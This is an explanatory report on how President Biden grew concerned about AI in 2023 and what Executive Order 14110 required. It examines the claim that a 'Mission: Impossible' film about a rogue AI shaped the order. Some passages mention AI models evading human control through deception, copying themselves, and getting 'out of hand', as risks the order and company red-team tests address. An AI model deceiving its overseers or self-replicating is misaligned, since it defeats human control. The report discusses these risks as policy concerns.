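# How Joe Biden grew alarmed about AI before the October 2023 executive order

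## What did Biden see and say about AI before he signed the order?

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence, which was at the time the broadest action the US government had taken on AI. An executive order is a written directive from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. Almost seven months before Biden signed the order, a reporter asked him whether AI was dangerous, and he replied that it remained to be seen.

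OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed requests in fluent prose, in November 2022. It gained a million users in five days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks*, and Google reacted by declaring a "code red". ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. People can use such tools to make deepfakes, which are AI-made audio, images or video that pass for recordings of real people or events. They can also use them for voice cloning, which imitates a person's voice from a short recording.

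Three of Biden's staff matter to the story. Arati Prabhakar, his science adviser, directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. She is an engineer and applied physicist who had led the Defense Department's advanced research agency and worked in Silicon Valley as an executive and venture capitalist (Fortune, *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be coming*, 2023). Jeff Zients was the White House chief of staff, and his office ran the work on AI policy. His deputy, Bruce Reed, gave the best-known account of Biden's private reactions to AI in an interview for Boak and O'Brien's *Biden signing new AI order* (2023), an Associated Press (AP) report. The account includes the detail that Biden had watched a "Mission: Impossible" film.

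### The ChatGPT demonstration

Prabhakar showed Biden ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. They first asked it to explain to a first grader a lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware, Biden's home state, and its answer began with something like "OK, kiddo". According to Quartz, drawing on Prabhakar's interview with Wired, New Jersey was on Biden's mind because he had just given the National Medal of Arts to Bruce Springsteen, who is from there. Next they asked for a Supreme Court brief, which Prabhakar thought read like very formal legal analysis. She recalled in TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024) that they then asked for a song. Biden also saw an AI-made picture of his dog, Commander, sitting behind the Resolute desk in the Oval Office.

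Prabhakar said that Biden already knew about the technology but had not experienced it directly, and that his first reaction was amazement at what it could do. He then immediately asked how people would use it, what other countries were doing, and what the implications and risks were.

The accounts differ on the date. Biden presented Springsteen's medal on March 21, 2023, which puts the session in late March if he had "just" done so. TIME places it six months before the order, closer to the end of April. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023, ABC News) also cites a White House official who described an April lesson in which Biden saw ChatGPT at work, AI images of himself and of Commander, and deepfake videos of himself. There may have been more than one session. March is the better date for the ChatGPT prompts because the Springsteen detail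 ties them to a public event, while "six months" may be an approximation from memory.

TIME also suggested that the order might not have happened without Prabhakar, though that is hard to test. The administration had started on AI policy before ChatGPT came out. In October 2022 it published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles with no enforcement, and in February 2023 Biden signed an earlier executive order directing agencies to protect the public from discriminatory algorithms. The demonstration probably made a subject his administration was already working on more vivid to Biden.

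### April and May: from "it could be" to "enormous danger"

On April 4 Biden met with the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of scientists, engineers and executives that Prabhakar co-chaired. The discussion was private (Ambrose, *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*, 2023), but reporters heard Biden's opening remarks. He said that AI could help with disease and climate change, but that the country had to address potential risks to its society, economy and national security, and he mentioned bias and disinformation. He also said technology companies had a responsibility to make their products safe before releasing them. When he finished, a reporter asked whether he thought AI was dangerous. He answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be" (*Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology*, 2023).

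Italy had temporarily blocked ChatGPT over data privacy the week before Biden's remarks, and European Union lawmakers were negotiating rules for high-risk AI. In *Biden warns tech execs that they must 'address the risks to society'* (Miller, 2023), Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI said the United States had taken a more laissez-faire approach. He doubted that Biden's remarks would change this, though he welcomed the attention they drew.

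A month later Biden spoke more bluntly. On May 4 Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other senior officials, including Zients, Reed and Prabhakar, met four chief executives at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Biden dropped by, said he hoped the visitors could "educate us" and told them their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", O'Brien and Boak reported in *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks*, citing a video he posted on Twitter. In the milder official summary (White House, 2023), he reminded the companies of their fundamental responsibility to make products safe and secure before deploying them, a point he had already made in April.

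Biden may have watched deepfakes of himself between the two remarks, if the official who spoke to Landers and Barr had the month right. But nobody has linked the change of tone to that session, and he may just have spoken more freely to executives than to a reporter calling out a question.

### June: the experts' fears

On June 1, Biden began to repeat in public what AI researchers had told him. In his *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy* (2023), he said that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office and that some were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning".

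Biden said more a week later, in *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023). Sunak, the British prime minister, had opened by recalling that pioneers of the field had warned about AI only the week before. Biden said that the "very architects" of the technology worried about it "getting out of hand", and that some industry leaders were concerned a machine might begin to think for itself. He said he knew this sounded like science fiction, and that some of it was close to that. AI might cure cancer, he said, but it might also do "great damage if it's not controlled". In the same answer, he asked for everything AI produced to carry a watermark, a signal embedded in the content so that people can detect its origin, though he admitted that he was overstating the point.

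These are the most dramatic things Biden said about AI all year, and each time he attributed the dramatic part to other people. He passed on scientists' worry about machines overtaking human thought, and called the prospect staggering. His retellings are a fair guide to what had struck him but a poor record of what people said, because he was loose with details. He told the cadets there were twelve scientists before correcting himself to eight. He also told the press, alongside Sunak, that he had convened about thirteen AI leaders, but the White House list for May 4 names four chief executives.

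On June 20 he met another group of eight at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco, this time including several prominent critics of the technology industry. Among the guests were Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the Berkeley chemist Jennifer Doudna. Before the press left, Biden told them, "I have a lot to learn" (*Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who took part, afterward called him "very engaged". The quote comes from press coverage selected by the White House and preserved in the American Presidency Project's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers in San Francisco, California* (2023), but it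 fits what others reported. According to Boak and O'Brien, Biden told the group to take as long as they needed.

On the day of the San Francisco meeting, *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs to debate the future* (Boak, 2023) reported that top officials were meeting on AI two or three times a week and that Zients's office was developing actions the government could take over the coming weeks. CNN's account the same day, which the White House included in its selection, mentioned executive orders among the policies officials were preparing.

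### July: company promises and the lesson of social media

On July 21 Biden announced that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had made voluntary safety commitments, which had no legal force. He called them a promising step. "Realizing the promise of AI by managing the risk", he said, would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight", and he would take executive action in the weeks ahead. He said in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the idea that the next ten years would bring more technological change than the past fifty had been "an astounding revelation to me".

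In that speech he compared AI to social media, which he said had shown "the harm that powerful technology can do without the right safeguards in place". He had said nearly the same thing on April 4 and June 20. The April version was the fullest, with a passage on young people's mental health, self-image and hopelessness. All three times, he then asked Congress for a privacy law that would limit the collection of personal data, ban advertising targeted at children, and make companies put health and safety first. He had made that request in his State of the Union address, so he was applying an older argument about technology companies to AI.

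Three nearly identical sentences show that a speechwriter was involved, and they cannot prove how much the comparison mattered to Biden in private. Boak and O'Brien give some reason to think it mattered a good deal. They reported that Biden believed the government had been late to address the risks of social media and that young Americans were now living with the results. Consistent with this, Zients recalled Biden instructing, "We can't move at a normal government pace." In August, Prabhakar told Fortune that she had no date for the planned order, only the word "fast", which came "directly from the top". She also said the companies' good intentions could go only so far because they had to operate in a market.

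### The autumn meetings and Obama's advice

Biden's language hardened a little in September. On September 19, in *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2023), he said that AI held "both enormous potential and enormous peril" and that governments had to make sure people governed the technology, not the reverse. Eight days later he met his science council again, in San Francisco. In *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023), he said AI presented "profound risk" if the country did not handle it well, added that "we can't kid ourselves", and promised executive action that fall. He also said that foreign leaders kept asking him about AI, and that the leading developers he had met differed vastly about its potential and its dangers. These remarks are one of the few places where he acknowledged that the experts disagreed.

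At a Cabinet meeting on October 2, Biden listed "the promise and peril of artificial intelligence" among the day's business and noted that the previous meeting had covered it too (*Remarks Prior to a Cabinet Meeting*, 2023). On October 26, he gathered his aides in the Oval Office to review and finalize the order. They had planned on 30 minutes and took 70, Boak and O'Brien reported, in a week when he was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine, the war between Israel and Hamas, and the choice of a new House speaker.

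Biden also discussed AI with former President Barack Obama over lunch in June 2023, a White House official told Landers and Barr. Obama's White House had published a report on AI's future in 2016, and he had followed the subject since. He also met AI company leaders, pressing them on national security and on bias and discrimination, and talked with researchers, advocates and members of Congress, including the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Zients called his advice "critical". The work Obama's aides described is closer to consultation than to drafting, though ABC credited him in its headline with helping to draft the order. The claims about his influence come from his own staff and from a White House that had reason to be generous to him.

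### The signing speech

Biden signed the order in the East Room on October 30. The liveliest part of his speech was about voice cloning. He said fraudsters could take a three-second recording of a person's voice and generate an imitation good enough to fool the person's family. Then he changed that to "fool you". He said he had watched a fake of himself and wondered, "When the hell did I say that?" The audience laughed, and he went on to describe a scammer who calls a relative, pretends to be a loved one in trouble, and asks for money. He said people had a right to know when AI had generated or altered what they were hearing or watching.

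Biden's other fears in *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023) included chemical, biological and nuclear risks, hackers using AI to find weaknesses in software, lost privacy, bias in decisions about housing and jobs, and possible disruption to workers' jobs. He had previously cited social media as a precedent for AI, but now he said AI was making it more addictive by using teenagers' personal data to work out what would keep them on their devices.

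Biden saw many benefits in AI. He said it was already helping the National Weather Service predict the weather, helping to run the Webb space telescope and finding commuters the shortest way home. It might also help fight climate change and end "cancer as we know it". He thought AI might bring the greatest change of his lifetime. But he said it "must be governed" if the country was to get the benefits and avoid the harm, and he saw no way around that.

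### How far his stated view moved

Biden's view of AI changed less than the shift from "It could be" to "It must be governed" suggests. His prepared remarks on April 4 already contained most of the risks he later listed, and by May 4 he was speaking of "enormous danger." His hopes hardly changed, and he spoke of AI helping with disease and climate change in both the first speech and the last. He did move from saying AI might be dangerous to saying it was, and most of that change came within a month.

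His position on who should act changed more. In April he said companies had a responsibility to make AI safe, and he wanted Congress to pass a privacy law. By July the companies had made him promises, and he was saying that these would not be enough. By October he was prepared to compel developers, and he invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and demand information from it for national defense.

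His fears also became more concrete and closer to ordinary life. The signing speech does not mention the thinking machines he talked about in June, and most of the dangers it describes come from people who misuse AI or deploy it carelessly. Speechwriters and policy staff shaped the speech, so the change may reflect what the order could plausibly address more than what worried Biden most. The aside about his own cloned voice sounds less like a speechwriter's work, and any listener with a telephone could imagine the harm it describes.

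## Did a "Mission: Impossible" film change Biden's mind?

Biden watched a "Mission: Impossible" film whose villain is a rogue AI, and in the days after he signed the order, many outlets traced his alarm to it. The story comes from one sentence that Bruce Reed gave the AP, and Reed did not claim that the film had led to the order.

### What Reed told the Associated Press

Boak and O'Brien published their report on the morning of October 30, before the signing. Most of it is about the order and the meetings that preceded it. Late in the article, they wrote that AI was "seemingly inescapable" for Biden and gave the example of a weekend at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, when he relaxed by watching "Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One". The film's villain is "the Entity", a sentient AI that sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes, then gets loose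 on the internet. Governments compete to control it, while the hero, a secret agent played by Tom Cruise, decides that someone has to destroy it.

Reed watched the film with the president. He told the reporters that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

Reed's sentence is a little tangled, but he took it for granted that Biden was already worried before the film, and said it gave him more to worry about. He did not say that the film changed Biden's mind, sped up the order or influenced its contents.

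Earlier in the article, Reed gave a fuller account of what had affected Biden, citing only real examples of AI. He said the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and bad poetry written by AI. He had also seen and heard voice cloning, which Reed called "incredible and terrifying" because it could turn three seconds of someone's voice into a whole fake conversation. Boak and O'Brien reported that the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labeling and watermarking AI content, and that he wanted to protect older Americans from scammers who imitate a loved one's voice on the phone. They did not link the film to any part of the order.

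Some of what he heard was encouraging. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist told him how AI could explain the origins of the universe. Another scientist showed him how it could model extreme weather such as 100-year floods, which past data no longer predict well because the climate has changed.

### The dates

The film opened in US cinemas on July 12, 2023. No one has publicly given the date of the Camp David viewing. The AP reporters wrote only "one weekend", and *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* (Hagy and Jones, 2023), a Fortune article, said it was unclear when Biden had watched it. Unless the White House got an early copy, he saw it between mid-July and the end of October.

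The film is very unlikely to be why Biden decided to act. Before it opened, he had spoken of "enormous danger" in May and, six weeks ahead of the opening, had passed on scientists' fear that AI would overtake human thinking, which is close to the film's premise. His staff were preparing federal action in June, and he promised it in a public speech on July 21, when the film had been out for only one weekend.

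The film could still have had a smaller effect, given the dates. Biden might have watched it in August, for example, and pressed his staff harder afterward, and his language hardened a little in September. But if a story about a rogue machine had influenced him, he would probably have talked more about rogue machines after July, and he talked about them less. The closest he came was at the United Nations in September, when he said that people had to govern the technology and not the reverse.

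Biden did not mention the film in his signing speech, although he had a good opportunity to. Shortly before he signed the order, he left his prepared text to talk about deepfakes of himself, including his faked voice, according to Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI*.

The film's Entity imitates people's voices, as the AI in the real demonstrations did. The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission* noted that the Entity imitates the voice of Benji, a member of the hero's team. The film could have made voice cloning more vivid to Biden, but according to one official, he had already watched deepfakes of himself in April.

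### How the story grew

The retellings began the day the AP report came out, and more followed over the next three days. Those discussed here all rely on Reed's AP interview, and none adds a second witness or a date for the viewing.

Some reports stayed fairly close to what he had said. GameSpot's *Mission Impossible* article reported that Biden "became even more worried" about AI. Kilander (2023), in the Independent's *Biden's AI concerns were fuelled by a Mission*, wrote in his first sentence that the film had boosted Biden's concerns, and then described the months of official meetings. Both writers took "plenty more to worry about" to mean that Biden had become more worried, which is a natural reading of the remark.

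Other writers connected the film to the order. Hagy and Jones wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign it, though they added that the order had been months in the making. Blaze News' *Villain in action movie helped prompt Joe Biden's latest executive order* said the film made him "even more determined" and attributed to Biden a statement that the villain had further inspired him, though Reed had quoted no such statement. ComicBook.com's *Mission: Impossible - Dead Reckoning Made President Joe Biden Afraid of AI* reported without qualification that Biden "was inspired to issue such an order after watching" the film. The A.V. Club's headline said he "apparently started taking AI seriously after" it, which contradicts Reed's account that the concern came first. Further down, the writer acknowledged that the film was not the only thing that had convinced Biden.

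Several writers also changed the order of Reed's remarks. Boak and O'Brien had quoted him first on the fake images and cloned voices, and much later on the film. GameSpot, The A.V. Club and Blaze News all put the film first, and Blaze wrote that Reed "went on to say" that other things had alarmed Biden as well. Military.com's *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023) went further and reversed the emphasis, reporting that the screening had "particularly alarmed" Biden, though it also mentioned his concern about fake images and cloned voices. These versions make the real demonstrations seem secondary to the film.

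GameSpot, The A.V. Club and Blaze News also called Reed the chief of staff, which was Zients's job. The mistake is minor, but it suggests that they wrote quickly.

### What commentators made of it

The A.V. Club treated the story mostly as a joke, imagining what Biden might achieve if Cruise made a film about climate change, gerrymandering or health care costs.

Bryan Chai was more serious in *Is Biden's Monday Executive Order Influenced by Something He Saw*, a commentary for the conservative website The Western Journal. He found it worrisome that Biden was "seemingly allowing bombastic (but admittedly fun) action movies to dictate real-world policy". His evidence was Reed's sentence, which does not support that claim. He also faulted Reed for citing the submarine scene as a danger, but the AP reporters, not Reed, described that scene. Chai called rogue, sentient AI laughably far from a real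 problem, but Biden had heard the worry from scientists before the film came out.

Chai had a better point when he said that the fake pictures and cloned voices still needed a human to request them. But Biden saw it the same way, since the danger he described at the signing was a human fraudster.

Taylor Millard of InsideSources joked in *Not Much 'Intelligence' in Biden's AI Executive Order, Experts Say* that the order "may be the only presidential executive order ever inspired by Tom Cruise", and wrote that the film had reportedly left the president shaken. He then quoted Shane Tews, a cybersecurity fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Tews did not understand why people's minds went to films, but thought it was because they lacked examples to replace "that 'Terminator' feeling". Her explanation may well be true of the public, but it fits Biden poorly,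 because by the time the film opened he had used ChatGPT with his science adviser and questioned the heads of the companies that build such systems.

Millard also reported a complaint that the White House was spreading fear about existential threats, and he illustrated it with a speech by Vice President Harris. Her example was a flood of AI-made disinformation that leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction, which she called an existential threat to democracy. That fear was about tools people already had in 2023 rather than a rogue machine.

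Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the science fiction charge without using the anecdote. In a column against the order, he dismissed fears of human extinction as "scenarios pulled from the plots of dystopian science fiction books and movies". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes those fears seriously, quoted the phrase in *Reactions to the Executive Order*. Mowshowitz thought Thierer had worded other parts of the column carefully and was disappointed by his derision here. He also thought many of the order's opponents were reacting to rules it did not contain. Thierer's phrase is also a weak argument, because a danger can appear in a film and still be real.

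Mowshowitz himself claimed more for the film than the evidence supports, though from the opposite side. In *Mission Impossible: Dead Reckoning Part 1 AI Takeaways*, he republished his review because of the film's "new historical importance" and joked that it now deserved a higher rating. He wrote that it had made Biden "far more worried about AI alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, but Reed had not mentioned alignment. One reader commented that the story that the film caused the order was "now my favorite conspiracy theory", and another wondered whether making films was an undervalued way to influence US policy.

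Mowshowitz thought the film's plan for stopping the Entity was nonsense, but he found it believable that governments would try to control a dangerous AI when they ought to destroy it. He admitted that this was only "sort of" evidence, since someone had made the story up. It is a reason to think an official could learn something from the film, but it does not show that Biden did.

*Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, one of the harshest criticisms of the order, does not mention the film. The article, from the technology business newsletter Stratechery, cites the policy analyst Gregory Allen to explain Washington's sudden urgency about AI. Allen named ChatGPT first, then a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and Allen said it was hard to overstate its effect on the capital. The article expresses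 suspicion of the signers, because regulation tends to protect companies that are already ahead.

Allen was talking about Washington in general, not about Biden. Still, the statement was probably the warning that Sunak brought up beside Biden in June. It is more likely than the film to have influenced Biden, because he discussed its message in public within days.

### Reagan and "WarGames"

The evidence that a film influenced a president is stronger for Ronald Reagan, who watched "WarGames" in 1983. In the film, a teenager breaks into the computers of NORAD, the North American air defense command, thinks he has found a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. Lawrence Lasker, one of the writers, had known the Reagans since childhood and arranged for them to see it at Camp David. They watched it on June 4, the day after its release. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was in the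 room, recalled in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity* that everyone was quiet when the film ended, until Nancy Reagan asked whether it could really happen.

The following Wednesday, Reagan met with officials and members of Congress at the White House. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, the president put down his index cards, told them the plot at length and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing was possible. Vessey returned a week later and told him "the problem is much worse than you think," a reply Kaplan also reported in *WarGames and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016).

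Vessey's aides had taken the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency. Kaplan writes that the question prompted a series of memos, working groups and studies. These led 15 months later to NSDD-145, a confidential directive on the security of telecommunications and computer systems, signed on September 17, 1984.

In this account, Reagan watched the film on a known date, asked a named general a question in front of witnesses, got an answer, and later issued a directive on the subject. For Biden, there is only one witness and no date for the viewing. Nobody has reported that he asked his staff whether an AI could do what the Entity does, or that he assigned any work because of the film. His staff were also already working on AI before it opened, whereas Kaplan says the work on NSDD-145 started with Reagan's question.

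Even with Reagan, the danger shown in the film was already known. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who advised the film's writers, had warned the Defense Department about computer intrusion for years. Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, told MEL that the department had ignored Ware until his warning came back to it through the film and Reagan. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) adds that members of Congress watched clips from the film at hearings on anti-hacking legislation that later developed into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

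Weinberg doubted that films shaped Reagan's policies at all. He said Reagan watched them for entertainment and had formed his views on nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union before seeing any film at Camp David. But that objection concerns nuclear policy, and the directive was about computers. Weinberg also agreed that "WarGames" had stayed on Reagan's mind.

The Reagan story has also become more dramatic in retelling. Reagan asks a question in Kaplan's book, but *Fred Kaplan Discusses Cyber Warfare, Secrecy*, the Modern War Institute's summary of a talk Kaplan gave at West Point, says that Reagan ordered his national security advisers to investigate the threat.

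### Reed's later account

Reed talked about Biden's reactions again in *From White House Strategy to Youth Safety Tools*, episode 119 of Sidecar's podcast Sidecar Sync. The episode is undated, but Reed refers to OpenAI's Sora video tool as just released and California's law on social media warning labels as just passed, so it was probably recorded in autumn 2025. The episode's number suggests it was released in early 2026. Reed had left government by then, and he became head of AI at Common Sense Media in March 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (2026).

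One of the hosts asked when the administration had realized it needed to pay close attention to AI. Reed said that some colleagues had worried about it before ChatGPT, mainly for national security reasons, but that most people in the White House had not seen it coming. He said Biden got involved quickly. Truth was already fragile in politics, Reed said, and the ability to make deepfakes "scared the heck out of him" because governments and societies depend on trust. Reed added that families might need a secret word to be sure who was calling them, a problem close to the scam Biden had described at the signing.

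The film did not come up, even though one of the hosts had talked about using Common Sense's ratings to choose films for Friday nights. This proves little, since nobody asked Reed about it. His job also gives him a reason to dwell on deepfakes. The transcript was automatically generated and gets the name of Anthropic's chief executive wrong, so Reed's exact words are uncertain. But what he said about Biden is consistent with his AP interview and with Biden's own remarks at the signing.

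Reed's line about the film may have been a dry joke. He made one on the podcast, where he said scammers had approached elderly members of his family, who "happily were too hard of hearing to fall for it".

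## What did the order require, and which of Biden's worries does it reflect?

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mostly assigned tasks to federal agencies. It takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register. Reed told Sidecar that, as far as his colleagues could tell, it was the longest executive order in American history, partly because cabinet members were so keen for their departments to contribute. Its main requirements for AI companies are in section 4, on safety and security.

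### What companies had to report

The order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order used this term for a broadly capable model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It listed three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using these abilities.

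Companies had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how they protected those weights. They had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm, and describe what they had done to make the model safer.

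The Commerce Department was to decide which models the duty covered. Until it did, the duty applied to models trained using more than 10^26 operations, or basic arithmetic steps. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

The number of operations in a training run is the computer's speed multiplied by the time it runs. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second at full capacity would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. At 40 percent of capacity, it would take about 29 days. Training a biological model on the same cluster at full capacity would reach the lower threshold for such models in under 17 minutes.

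Six weeks before the signing, Jeff Alstott told a Senate subcommittee that 10^26 operations was several times more than any AI system had used (*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, 2023). Alstott was a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the government. If he was right, the general threshold covered no existing model and was aimed at the next generation.

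Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves. The interim rule covered machines in a single data center with fast connections and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

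### Testing standards, DNA orders and watermarks

The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and for developing AI safely, and to start work on benchmarks for dangerous abilities. It told the Energy Department to build tools to test whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. NIST's guidelines were meant to encourage common industry standards, and the order did not itself make companies follow them. For critical infrastructure, however, it told officials to take steps toward making safety guidelines mandatory.

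The provisions on synthetic DNA addressed the danger that someone could use AI to design a biological weapon and then order its genetic material from a supplier. The order gave the White House science office 180 days to produce a framework that encouraged suppliers to screen orders and customers. Suppliers did not have to follow it, but federal agencies that funded life-sciences research would require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that did.

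Watermarking has the best-documented connection to Biden's own worries, because the AP report tied it directly to his concern about fakes. The order gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on methods for labeling AI-made content, detecting it and tracing its origin, and another 180 days to write guidance. The White House budget office would then tell agencies how to label the government's own content, but the order did not require any company to watermark anything.

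In his *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, Biden promised that, thanks to these standards, people who got a call from a relative would know the voice was real. Guidance on labels could not achieve that, because a fraudster has no reason to use a tool that labels its output.

The order's sections on civil rights, workers and consumers match the concerns about bias and jobs that Biden had raised since the spring. They mainly call for reports and guidance. The attorney general was to report on AI in sentencing, parole and predictive policing. Other departments were to issue guidance on discrimination in tenant screening and in hiring by federal contractors, and on automated decisions about public benefits. The Labor Department was to publish best practices for employers, and the president's economic advisers were to study AI's effect on the labor market. The order only "encouraged" independent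 regulators to use their powers against fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy. Biden still looked to Congress for limits on data collection and targeted advertising.

### The voluntary commitments

Much of the reporting duty grew out of promises that seven companies made in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies would red-team major new models, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They would also develop watermarks or other ways of tracing AI-made audio and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, support research on harms to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. The commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than any yet released.

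The red-teaming promise closely resembles the order's list of test results that companies had to report until NIST issued its guidance:

| Danger | What companies promised to test | Results the order told them to report |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Lower barriers to biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Lower barriers to biological weapons for non-state actors |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities | Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities |
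| Use of tools | Interaction with other systems, including control of physical ones | Using software or tools to influence real or virtual events |
| Self-copying | Models making copies of themselves | Self-replication or propagation |
| Bias | Bias, discrimination and other harms to society | Not on the list |

Reed told Sidecar that the voluntary commitments were the most important things the administration had put into the order. He said the companies were eager to make them, and that the White House brought together competitors who could not lawfully agree on practices among themselves.

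The order also reflects the fear Biden had relayed in June, that machines might get out of hand. Its example of a model that evades human control is close to that fear, as are its tests for self-copying, though the July commitments already included those tests. Any link between Biden's conversations with scientists and the order's wording is an inference.

Some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the systems or hold the companies accountable, according to the AP report in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023). When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action" and said that an executive order was in development.

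### RAND and the White House staff

The commitments contain no computing threshold and do not mention the Defense Production Act. Both appear in earlier proposals from RAND. Its president, Jason Matheny, suggested using the act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models in his April testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). His June testimony to a House committee, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave nearly the same list and added a threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs. Alstott repeated that figure in September and also called for screening of DNA orders.

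This close match does not prove that RAND wrote the provisions. Other sources document that RAND helped, but how much of the wording it supplied is disputed. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for section 4. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican critic of the order, cited that report in a letter to Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He added that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before the signing, and that a RAND spokesperson later described it as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), which also summarizes the Politico report, says that RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday described RAND's purpose as doing research and sharing it.

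Outside advice also came from groups other than RAND. In May 2023, Prabhakar's office asked the public for advice on AI policy. In its *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence" Request for Information* (2023), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended risk assessments and evaluations around the release of the most advanced models.

Ben Buchanan worked on AI at the National Security Council and later became special adviser for AI in Zients's office. In *International AI Policy* (2024), an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he discussed the order as his team's work. He also recalled arguing, as a professor, that computing power mattered more than data in the competition over AI. A threshold based on computing power fits that view, but he did not say he chose it. Reed credited "a couple of great people"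 with driving the work on the order but did not name them.

*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Matheny, then a White House official, recruited Buchanan into government from a Georgetown University research center that Matheny had founded. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. The center got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

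These documents establish professional and financial ties, but the article never mentions the order. Its main example of Buchanan's influence is the restriction of chip exports to China, which Anthropic later supported. Extending the story to the reporting duty requires inferring that people with shared backgrounds and funders also wrote that provision. The paper conceded that the ties do not show that donors dictated anyone's opinions. Buchanan told the paper that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

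### Did companies have to "prove" their systems were safe?

At the signing, Biden said he was using the Defense Production Act to make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them. He said they would have to share "rigorous independent test results".

The order required companies to report the results of relevant red-team tests, but the testers did not have to be independent. Before NIST issued its guidance, a company had to report only the tests it had chosen to run. Section 4 set no minimum level of safety for models and gave the government no power to block a release, so a company could have reported alarming results and still released the model.

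Alstott had proposed something much closer to Biden's description. He wanted independent assessments before, during and after training, and compared them to federal reviews of rocket launches. He also suggested that unsafe models could be held back until their developers fixed them.

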